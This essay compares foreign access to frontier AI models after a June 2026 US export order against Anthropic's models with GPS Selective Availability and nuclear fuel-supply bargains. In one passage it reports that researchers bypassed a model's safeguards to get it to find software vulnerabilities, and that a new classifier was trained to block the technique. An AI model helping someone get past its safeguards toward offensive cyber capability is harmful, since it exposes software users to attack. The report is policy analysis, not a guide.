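The supplier can raise p by catching more cheats, but p matters less when s is high. With the numbers above, the company leaves once s passes about 16%. If it had no alternative, it would start breaking the terms once s passed 60%, because it would have too little to lose.

### A promise that the developer can't make

A developer can promise its customers notice periods and years of service, but it still has to obey a lawful order from its government. The most it can offer is to fight such an order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Microsoft tried to reassure Europeans by pledging to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services. A lawsuit is useful against a ban that lasts for years, but much less so against one that lasts for weeks, unless a judge quickly puts the order on hold.

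Anthropic obeyed the US government's June order to suspend access on the evening it arrived. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. It objected to how the government had used the power, but an order that followed a better procedure would still cut off foreign customers.

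Buying the same model through a large cloud company does not help either. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses using the Anthropic models through the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. They also see a commercial reason not to cut foreign customers off, since American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But in June the government overrode that interest within hours.

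### From the executive order to the letter

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

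Section 3(c) offered foreign customers only limited reassurance. It states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but the disclaimer doesn't apply to other sections, and section 5 preserves the agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department relied on one of those powers, export control, though lawyers dispute whether it extends that far.

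Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos Preview on the same day as the executive order. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On Friday 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. An American official confirmed that the order existed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, but Just Security noted that the government had published neither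 the order nor its reasons.

The immediate damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the new models into production work had to stop mid-task. These businesses had no warning and usually no claim under their contracts.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a Reuters report on the letter, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (CNA, 2026). Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the permission covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access.

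No foreign organisation was on the list. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its remaining Glasswing partners, American and foreign. The foreign partners had passed Anthropic's vetting, which is about as much as a customer can do to show that it is trustworthy, but this did not protect them from the government's order. Their exclusion undermines the second belief more than the original shutdown did, because Anthropic could blame the shutdown on having no time to sort its users.

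The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic pulled the models, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

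Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to giving US officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may reduce the chance of another surprise, because officials who have tested a model for weeks are less likely to recall it three days after launch. But Anthropic made them to the US government, and foreign customers got no promise of notice or consultation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between the company and the administration a "fragile truce".

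The shutdown lasted about 5% of a year, whereas the example above assumed that a cut-off leaves the customer with nothing. A company that expects only short interruptions should usually stay with the better model. It has reason to leave if its work can't stop for three weeks, or if it thinks the next order could last much longer.

### Competing accounts of the trigger

By Anthropic's account, the government acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when it tested them. If so, keeping Fable 5 from China did not deny it the ability to find these vulnerabilities, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could already do so.

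Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. It also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. All these results come from Anthropic, whose product was under suspicion, and the government hasn't published its own.

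The day after the order, Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, gave a different account. Citing one unnamed person, he reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised China in the export-control talks, according to *China may have accessed Mythos*, a summary of a Verge article by the news aggregator AInauten. Both the claim and the denial therefore rest on thin evidence. A senior official then told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the reported vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

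These accounts can all be true. An order barring foreigners fits a fear of Chinese access better than a fault in the safeguards, because an American criminal could exploit the fault just as well. But the government may have wanted the models off the market for everyone and used an export order because it was the quickest tool it had. The end of the controls fits the safeguards account better, since foreigners regained access to Fable 5 as soon as Anthropic had a new classifier.

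A foreign customer would prepare differently for each of these causes. If the cause was weak safeguards, the customer could roughly gauge the risk by following published tests of the models it uses. Suspected Chinese access would be much harder to plan for, because the customer's own access would depend on the conduct of strangers and on intelligence reports it would never see. If the cause was distrust between the administration and Anthropic, a contract with a second American developer would be a reasonable precaution, but it would not protect the customer from an order covering the whole industry.

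### Allied governments and rival suppliers

Like Carney, French President Emmanuel Macron objected. He warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, citing another institute's account. A few days after the order, several allied leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in Évian. RUSI reports that the European leaders' meeting with them did not cover the directive and settled very little. Carney may have made his remark to the other leaders on a different occasion.

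By November the demands had become more specific and included priority access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the example, priority access would lower s for the four members other than the United States. It might raise s for all other countries, because a government that can spare its closest allies does less harm to its diplomatic relations when it shuts out everyone else.

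Rival suppliers advertised their independence from Washington almost immediately. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe three examples as responses to American policy. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

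All three models would probably have existed without the order, because the letter reached Anthropic early on Saturday morning, Beijing time, and nobody trains a frontier-class model over a weekend. Z.ai could still have brought a launch forward or rewritten its advertising in response, and Sakana's slogan is fairly good evidence that suppliers saw the order as a selling point.

The larger trends are also hard to attribute to the cut-off. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026, but most of that growth must have come before June. RUSI connects the cut-off with the EU's new technology sovereignty package and with a British consortium's plan for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The order may have won these projects political support, but Britain had set up its Sovereign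 AI Unit in 2025, and European legislation takes far longer than a few days to prepare.

A break in the trend after 12 June would be better evidence, for instance if foreign customers left American developers faster than before while American customers stayed. Outsiders can't check this from Anthropic's listing documents. It is reasonable to believe that the order gave many governments a new argument for alternatives, but it is too early to say how much business it moved.

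### What a dependent state can afford

A country's most ambitious response is to train its own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this unrealistic for any state except the United States and China, which together control about 90% of the computing power used for such models. They cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold per year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion, excluding the power station. A country that bought one would have to keep increasing its spending to keep up.

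Even rich countries that try to become self-sufficient in AI usually remain dependent on foreign partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still uses American chips. In return for them, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

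They recommend that other states buy cheaper kinds of control. The costs in this table are their own rough orders of magnitude.

| What the state controls | What it involves | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Domestic data centres that run open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and law | National authority over the data that models use, and legal power to audit them | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |
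| National models | Adapting open models to local languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | Independent tests of models, and people who can operate and adapt them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The option in the first row of the table protects a country most against a sudden cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copy of the weights instead of using an open model through somebody else's service, because a government can shut down a hosting service as easily as an API. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, which would cost $2 million to $3 million at the cost per chip of the large cluster above. A whole civil service would need many such sets, which is consistent with the estimate in the table.

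They also suggest using at least two independent suppliers, preferably one from each of the two producing countries, and regularly practising the switch to the open model. This makes sense for a tax office, but a defence ministry in an allied country may not want a Chinese supplier, in which case it would have to rely more on models it runs itself.

Open models also carry a political risk. In July, reports emerged that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. In response, 179 technology founders and companies sent a letter of protest, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement defending open models. If the United States pressed its allies to adopt such restrictions, Washington could control their access to this fallback too. Models already on a country's own computers would keep running but would slowly become outdated.

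Lagging behind the best models matters most in cybersecurity. A model from last year can sort through logs and help programmers review code, and it keeps getting cheaper as the cost of a given level of performance falls. But it may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with a better model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call access to older models "a floor, not parity", and argue that even a well-prepared country needs to negotiate for access to the best ones. Britain, for example, is spending £2 billion to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

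Their paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge that they are generalising from a single episode. The June order may prove to be an exception. But the precautions cost much less than frontier training, and they would also help if a supplier went bankrupt or doubled its prices. The US president gave the national security agencies similar advice in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, telling them to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

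### What happened when the United States gave up a switch

Customers can protect themselves by buying a fallback, but the supplier can still interrupt the service. Alternatively, the supplier can give up that ability, as the United States has partly done with the satellite navigation system GPS.

For years the American government used a feature called Selective Availability to make the civilian GPS signal less accurate for national security reasons, while its armed forces used a better one. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that the degradation would end at midnight on 1 May, making civilian positions up to ten times more accurate.

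At that point foreign users had only a promise, because the satellites could still degrade the signal. The government soon had strong reasons to break it. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the board in charge of GPS confirmed that it had not deliberately degraded the signal since May 2000 and did not intend to. In March 2003, as the Iraq war was beginning, the board again assured civilian users that GPS would remain available. Both statements appear on the US government's page *Selective Availability*. Because the government kept its promise through two wars, foreign users had better evidence of American intentions than the peacetime promise alone had given them.

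In September 2007 the government went further and decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. The Department of Defense's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) says this would remove a source of uncertainty that had worried civilian users around the world. Satellites already in orbit were unaffected, but once new ones had replaced them, a president could not bring the feature back by order alone, because the government would first have to design, build and launch different satellites.

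The United States gave up less than it might seem, however. The *Selective Availability* page also records that it kept the ability to prevent hostile use of GPS within a theatre of war. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), the military was developing ways to deny the signal in one region "in lieu of global degradation". The old feature had affected the whole world, including American drivers and ships, so the government was giving up a blunt tool while it developed a more targeted one. Its armed forces also kept a signal that still had advantages over the civilian one.

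Other powers built their own systems anyway. Europe funded Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and attribute these efforts to the mere possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence of the governments' motives. China had an obvious military reason, since it could expect to be inside the theatre of any war with the United States, where the American assurance did not apply. Europe had less reason to fear this and may also have wanted the industry and the prestige.

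Removing the feature let civilian users such as shipping companies and farmers rely on GPS without worrying that a crisis elsewhere would make it less accurate. But this did not persuade governments to depend on a foreign military for a service they considered essential, and probably no promise would have.

Foreigners also had some protection from Selective Availability, because the United States couldn't use it without harming its own civilians. Similarly, an order against foreigners in June 2026 left Americans without the models too. If developers get better at identifying users, as they must to catch distillers, the government will be able to shut out one country without inconveniencing anyone at home. Honest foreign customers would then be safer from a general shutdown but more vulnerable to one aimed at their country.

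An AI supplier could copy the GPS decision most closely by giving customers the weights of its models, since it could not then take them back. But AI customers, unlike civilian GPS users, have terms they could break, and the supplier would lose its power to cut off a customer that misused the model. If a supplier wants customers to believe both that they will keep access if they follow the terms and that they could lose it if they don't, it has to keep the ability to cut them off and accept limits on when anyone may use it. Proposed access guarantees for AI take this approach, as do much older arrangements for nuclear fuel.

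## How nuclear nonproliferation treats suppliers that keep the technology

Enrichment and reprocessing cause most of the disputes over nuclear exports, because each can produce material for either a power station or a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction and makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Most power reactors need a few per cent and a bomb usually needs about 90%, but a plant that can enrich uranium to the lower level can also enrich it to the higher one. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

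The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) openly treats states unequally on weapons, but it doesn't ban any state from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. A supplier that enriches uranium at home but refuses to sell enrichment plants is therefore adding its own restriction, and its customers can object that they never agreed to it.

### The bargain, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published on the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) website, has eleven articles, five of which make up the bargain. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides the inspectors.

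| Article | Who takes on the duty | The duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to hand over nuclear weapons, or help states without them to make them | Nobody under the treaty |
| II | All other members | Not to receive or make nuclear weapons | The IAEA, through Article III |
| III | All other members; exporters | To accept inspection of all peaceful nuclear activities; to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without the weapon only under inspection | The IAEA |
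| IV | All members | To respect each other's right to peaceful nuclear energy and help with "the fullest possible exchange" of technology | Nobody under the treaty |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Nobody under the treaty |

A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition, and no country can join them by testing a device later.

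The weapon states gave up little under Article I, since they had few reasons to give bombs away, but Article II required some of the other members to give up a real option to build their own. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), published with a set of declassified American documents, cites a 1974 intelligence estimate that Japan had the resources to produce weapons within a few years. Article III adds to the inequality by requiring inspections only in states without the weapon. The United States tried to soften this by offering its civil nuclear plants for inspection too.

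Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits members to pursue disarmament negotiations, addresses the complaint that nuclear-weapon states keep weapons they deny to others. But it sets no deadline and no procedure for determining whether a member has violated it. It also applies to every member, so a nuclear-weapon state can blame the others for the lack of progress.

Many states without nuclear weapons consider the promise unmet. More than half a century after the treaty, all five weapon states still have arsenals, and they have never negotiated together to abolish them. The weapon states correctly reply that American and Russian stockpiles are a fraction of their Cold War size, and they argue that the article requires only negotiation. However, the International Court of Justice held in a 1996 advisory opinion that members must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion.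 In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part.

States without nuclear weapons had more leverage before 1995. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether it should continue, and a majority could have renewed it for short periods in return for progress on disarmament. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended it indefinitely. A member can still leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but withdrawal is too drastic to be a routine bargaining tool.

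A country that wants an enrichment plant for its power stations has to rely on Article IV rather than Article VI. Article IV protects the right of all members to develop peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". A supplier can answer that the same article requires peaceful use to conform with the ban on weapons, and that an enrichment plant brings its owner close to having a weapon. The treaty leaves this dispute open, so suppliers have settled it mostly among themselves.

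### One seller's restraint and another seller's order

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test alarmed other suppliers, but none could do much alone. Ford (1976), in *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, acknowledged that the United States supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports and had not had a monopoly on nuclear technology for nearly a decade. He added that some suppliers had been prepared in 1974 to offer looser conditions to gain a competitive advantage.

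The United States initiated a meeting of the main suppliers in London in April 1975, where they began to agree on common guidelines. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has nearly 50 member governments. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them, and each government applies these through its own export licences. Members also tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that the buyer can't simply go to another member. The group has no court or inspectors, and any member can block a decision.

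The number of possible sellers greatly affects how well this works. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each item on the group's list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. If each manufacturer independently had a 90% chance of refusing a suspicious order, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 53% with six manufacturers and 0.2% with 59.

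The real chances are better than this because manufacturers do not decide independently. The guidelines are meant to make them decide alike, and all the manufacturers in one country need licences from the same government, so the number of governments matters more than the number of companies. But a single government outside the arrangement can still undo much of its effect.

To outsiders, the group looks like a club of sellers, because its members wrote the rules without the buyers and their companies compete for the buyers' orders. Ford evidently saw this problem. He warned against letting the controls become "an element of commercial competition" and insisted that the United States sought no competitive advantage from them, but customers had no way to check that assurance.

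The Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened its own case in 2008 when it exempted India from its main condition of supply, that buyers accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. India had never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty, and its 1974 nuclear test had prompted the suppliers' first meetings. Treaty members that had accepted full inspection could reasonably ask what they had gained by it.

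### Ford and Carter give up commercial reprocessing

The United States also tried restricting itself. On 28 October 1976, five days before he lost the presidential election, President Ford announced that the United States would hold off on commercial reprocessing until the world could deal with the risk of proliferation. He asked all countries to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years, and said that U.S. policy at home had to be compatible with what the country was asking of others.

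His opponent, Jimmy Carter, had gone further in a speech in San Diego that September. According to PBS, Carter promised to stop a large reprocessing plant under construction at Barnwell, South Carolina, until it was needed and safe, and then to allow it only on a multinational basis. In his 1977 *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*, President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and denied Barnwell federal money or encouragement. He also postponed the commercial use of breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume and were the main reason for wanting plutonium. He kept the American embargo on exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology.

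His officials intended foreign governments to notice. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department argued in an interagency review that "our domestic program, more than any other element, will convey a signal" about American intentions. The episode is therefore the closest historical test of whether a supplier can persuade others by giving up its own use of a technology.

However, the United States deferred only commercial reprocessing. It went on separating plutonium for weapons, including at the Savannah River Site, next to Barnwell. A foreign government that objected to the United States using the technology itself could still cite this work.

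The commercial sacrifice was also modest. A 1976 memorandum to Ford, in the records of the State Department's Office of the Historian, described reprocessing as "useful but not crucial" to nuclear power for at least the next 10 to 20 years. Spurgeon Keeny's *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* explains that until uranium ore becomes much more expensive, enriching fresh uranium is cheaper than separating plutonium from used fuel. Keeny had chaired the expert group whose report impressed Carter, so he was defending his own advice, but later events support him. Ronald Reagan reversed the policy in 1981, according to the campaign group SRS Watch's *Tribute to Jimmy Carter* (2024), yet Barnwell still ended in 1983 because American industry had no economic interest in reprocessing.

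This was less obvious in 1977. The spot price of uranium had recently risen from $8 to $40 a pound, and many experts expected a shortage that would make plutonium valuable. Carter therefore took some economic risk, though less than an energy-poor country would have taken by doing the same.

Carter may also have had political and commercial motives. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* describes how, as a candidate, he used his opposition to reprocessing to win over environmentalists while assuring the nuclear industry that he still supported commercial reactors. The United States also sold enriched uranium, the fuel that countries would need more of if they gave up plutonium, and Carter announced an expansion of American enrichment capacity in the same statement. An official in Tokyo or Paris could have believed Carter was sincere and still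 noticed that his policy helped American exports.

The American government had not always been strict about other countries' reprocessing either. *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy* (2011) argues that the agency that approved transfers of American-origin fuel between countries gave too little weight to the proliferation risk. In the spring of 1977, as Carter was announcing his policy, environmental groups petitioned the agency to tighten its procedures.

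### Japan and the Tokai plant

Japan was about to start a pilot reprocessing plant at the village of Tokai when Carter's policy took effect. According to the State Department's 1980 briefing *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, the United States had urged Japan in the late 1960s to build the plant. Japan had little fuel of its own and got 75% of its energy from Middle Eastern oil producers. The United States had influence over the plant because an agreement required both governments to find that inspectors could effectively safeguard American-origin fuel there.

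Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda publicly called the Tokai plant a matter of life and death. The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) reports that the new American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, persuaded Carter to drop his opposition by warning him that it would damage U.S.-Japan relations.

In the summer of 1977, a joint team examined 14 ways of operating the plant. Several would have avoided producing pure plutonium, by leaving it mixed with uranium (coprocessing) or keeping it highly radioactive, but none would reliably have prevented its diversion to weapons. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, then offered Carter three choices:

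- Let Japan run the plant as designed, with a limited amount of American-origin fuel, while testing better inspection equipment. This would cost about $15 million.
- Let Japan process about 70 tons of fuel as designed, then experiment with coprocessing. This could cost up to $380 million.
- Keep the plant closed until Japan had converted it to coprocessing. This could cost up to $400 million.

The officials recommended the middle option. They expected Japan to call the last one discriminatory, because the United States was not requiring Europeans to coprocess, "nor have we coprocessed ourselves". So even though the United States had given up commercial reprocessing, it still faced the complaint about unequal treatment.

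The United States also had to explain why Japan could run its reprocessing plant at Tokai if the American one at Barnwell was too dangerous to open. Barnwell was more than six times as large, and the American reactor programme did not need its plutonium. The United States already had experience of reprocessing, which Japan could claim to lack. That was a fair distinction, but it made the American sacrifice easier. A country that stopped before building its first plant would also give up the chance to learn how to reprocess.

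In September 1977 the United States and Japan agreed that Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel. According to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, Japan would store the plutonium for an initial two years instead of turning it into reactor fuel, and it shared the American view that using plutonium commercially would be premature. Japan still started the plant, even though it had accepted much of the American argument in writing.

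By November 1980 Japan had reprocessed about 79 tonnes of spent fuel and formed a consortium to build a second plant. It also wanted relief from the limit on reprocessing. American officials still hoped to delay the second plant until Japan's advanced reactors needed the plutonium. In 1987 the Reagan administration instead negotiated an agreement that gave Japan general consent in advance to reprocess American-origin fuel, and Congress approved it the next year. By 2017 Japan owned 48 tons of separated plutonium with no clearly defined use.

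During the 1977 talks, Ryukichi Imai, a senior Japanese nuclear executive and government adviser, suggested limiting work on plutonium to the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan. The American record calls this approach "frankly discriminatory". Japan evidently objected mainly to being left out itself, and it was willing to leave out others. South Korea, whose agreements with Washington do not allow it to reprocess, has since asked why it cannot do what Japan does.

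### Europe and the fuel-cycle evaluation

France and Britain had even less reason to follow Carter, since they were already reprocessing at home and earning money from fuel that Japan sent them. West Germany was planning its own plutonium programme. In June 1975 it had agreed to sell Brazil reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology, and it refused to cancel the deal despite pressure from Ford and Carter.

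But France and West Germany did accept something close to Ford's request for a pause in exports. France announced in December 1976 that it would authorise no further sales of reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977, though it kept its contract with Brazil. Both continued reprocessing at home and did not adopt the restraint that the United States applied to its own use of the technology.

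It is hard to credit the export pauses to the American example, because India's test had already caused alarm and Washington was putting direct pressure on particular sales. France also acted before Carter took office, although after Ford's announcement. South Korea and Taiwan gave up reprocessing under American pressure too, but Ford welcomed their decisions in the same speech in which he announced his own deferral, so his example cannot have caused them. Both countries depended on the United States for their defence, which probably influenced them more than American restraint at home.

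Carter took his case to the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study held during 1978 and 1979. He hoped it would identify ways to produce nuclear power without access to weapons material. According to the National Security Archive, the participants did not rank the alternatives by proliferation risk, found no technical way to remove or reduce the risk from reprocessing, and did not all agree that using plutonium in ordinary reactors was uneconomic. Keeny, who supported the policy, concedes that the United States had moved too quickly and was largely isolated. He says France, West Germany, Japan and Britain "vehemently rejected" abandoning plutonium.

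The example therefore failed to change the domestic programme of any major ally, though it may have prevented something worse. Keeny's group had predicted that an American decision to go ahead would increase other countries' interest in plutonium, and American negotiators would have had a weaker case in Tokyo if Barnwell had been starting up at the same time. The export pauses might also have been harder to obtain. These possibilities cannot be tested now, but they amount to a much smaller benefit than Carter hoped for.

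Cost eventually did more than persuasion to turn France and Japan away from large parts of the plutonium economy. Uranium was selling for about $12 a pound when Keeny wrote, less than a tenth of its mid-1970s price after adjusting for inflation. France's large breeder reactor had become a research project after long technical problems. Japan's Monju breeder operated for only 250 days in more than 20 years before the government decided to close it. American companies had lost interest for the same reason decades earlier, after spending far less.

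### Fuel in return for restraint

When Ford asked for restraint, he also said that countries that did without enrichment and reprocessing would have a right to reliable fuel, and that the United States would offer them binding letters of intent to supply it. Such supply assurances address the practical objection that export restraint makes a country that gives up its own plant dependent on someone else's.

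The United States was in a poor position to make the offer. Ford acknowledged in the same statement that US enrichment capacity had been fully committed since mid-1974, so the country had been unable to accept new orders. Brazil was among the customers whose future supply became uncertain, and this uncertainty is a common explanation for why it turned to West Germany a year later.

Customers also had new European suppliers. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up Urenco at the start of the 1970s, and France and its partners had founded Eurodif in 1973. Both existed before the United States closed its order books, but the closure gave buyers a strong reason to use them, even though the United States had wanted its customers to depend on American supply.

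In 1978 Congress made the assurance less credible by passing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which called for renegotiating earlier agreements and forbade reprocessing American-supplied fuel without American approval. Ford had already warned that customers feared "arbitrary new controls" long after they had signed agreements, and that suspending supply arbitrarily would damage nonproliferation. Japan complained bitterly about the Act, and by 1979 Gerard Smith, the president's representative for nonproliferation, was worried that allies saw the United States as an "unreliable" supplier. Congress had good nonproliferation reasons for the law, but customers learned from it that the United States could change the terms after they had signed.

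A later attempt instead gives the reserve to an international body, the IAEA. Its bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan received its fuel in 2019 and holds roughly enough for one full load of a large reactor. A country can apply if exceptional circumstances prevent it from getting fuel on the market or from another government, provided it accepts full IAEA inspection and is in good standing. It does not have to renounce enrichment.

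The fuel bank directly addresses the fear that one supplier will cut off a customer for political reasons, but it provides only modest insurance. One load would keep a single reactor running through a short dispute, but a country with ten reactors would need much more to get through a long one. A country that already wants its own enrichment plant is unlikely to give up that plan for the bank alone, and a government that really wants prestige or a route to a weapon would have no use for the bank.

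The United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. The United States can end cooperation if the Emirates breaks that promise. To protect the Emirates from being the only buyer in its region under this restriction, an accompanying document lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

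The agreement shows that a buyer will sometimes renounce a technology that its supplier keeps. But the Emirates had no enrichment industry to lose and could choose among reactor builders from several countries. They eventually bought from South Korea. Saudi Arabia has long resisted making the same promise, which suggests that the terms appeal mainly to countries that did not much want enrichment.

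### What research has found about example and control

In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) examines whether the weapon states would get more help with nonproliferation if they disarmed. He distinguishes several ways this might happen. For example, other states might feel obliged to reciprocate, or disarmament might strengthen the general norm against nuclear weapons. He compares these with the available evidence and concludes that disarmament would probably help, but only modestly, because other considerations also drive states' decisions.

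Kroenig (2016), in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, uses statistics to compare the size of the American nuclear arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with several outcomes, including whether other states sought nuclear weapons and how they voted on proliferation in the UN Security Council. He finds no evidence of a relationship.

This is evidence against the idea that cutting the number of warheads wins other states over. It is weaker evidence about giving up warheads entirely, because the United States has never done so and a state that objects to the inequality may see little difference between 30,000 warheads and 5,000. The data also cover only one arsenal, and its largest reductions came at the end of the Cold War, when much else changed. Knopf's modest effect could easily exist without showing up in such data. The Carter episode is consistent with both studies, since a partial sacrifice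 had little visible effect.

The treaty itself seems to have had more effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, find that members are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that countries that never wanted a bomb are also the most willing to sign. This result depends on how well their statistical model captures what governments wanted before they joined. If they are right, an unequal bargain can influence behaviour even when many members think the privileged side has not kept its part. Members also get inspections of their neighbours, which may be worth more to them than disarmament by a distant power.

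Researchers disagree more about supply controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studies the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that is now the standard way to enrich uranium. He argues that several countries developed centrifuges largely by themselves, with small teams and fairly simple tools, so suppliers cannot rely on export controls to stop a determined state. In Brazil, for example, the enrichment method bought from West Germany failed commercially, but the navy developed centrifuges in a separate programme.

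Koch (2019) gives the controls more credit in *Frustration and Delay*, arguing that they slowed nuclear programmes by forcing governments to use inferior or smuggled parts and to make things they would rather have bought. This is compatible with much of Kemp's argument. A government may eventually build what it cannot buy, but the extra years give it time to change its mind and give others time to find out and put pressure on it. The delay is worth less if the government remains determined throughout.

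### Scarce material, large sites and few sellers

Several features of nuclear technology made it easier to control. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country cannot obtain useful quantities of either without a reactor or an enrichment plant. Inspectors can count fuel rods and weigh uranium, and a reprocessing plant is hard to hide because it is large and full of radioactive material. In the 1970s, only a handful of governments could supply a complete plant, so they could meet as a small group in London. Centrifuges have weakened the controls by making plants easier to hide and foreign suppliers less necessary, because a country can build centrifuges itself and put them in a fairly ordinary building, but it still needs uranium to feed them.

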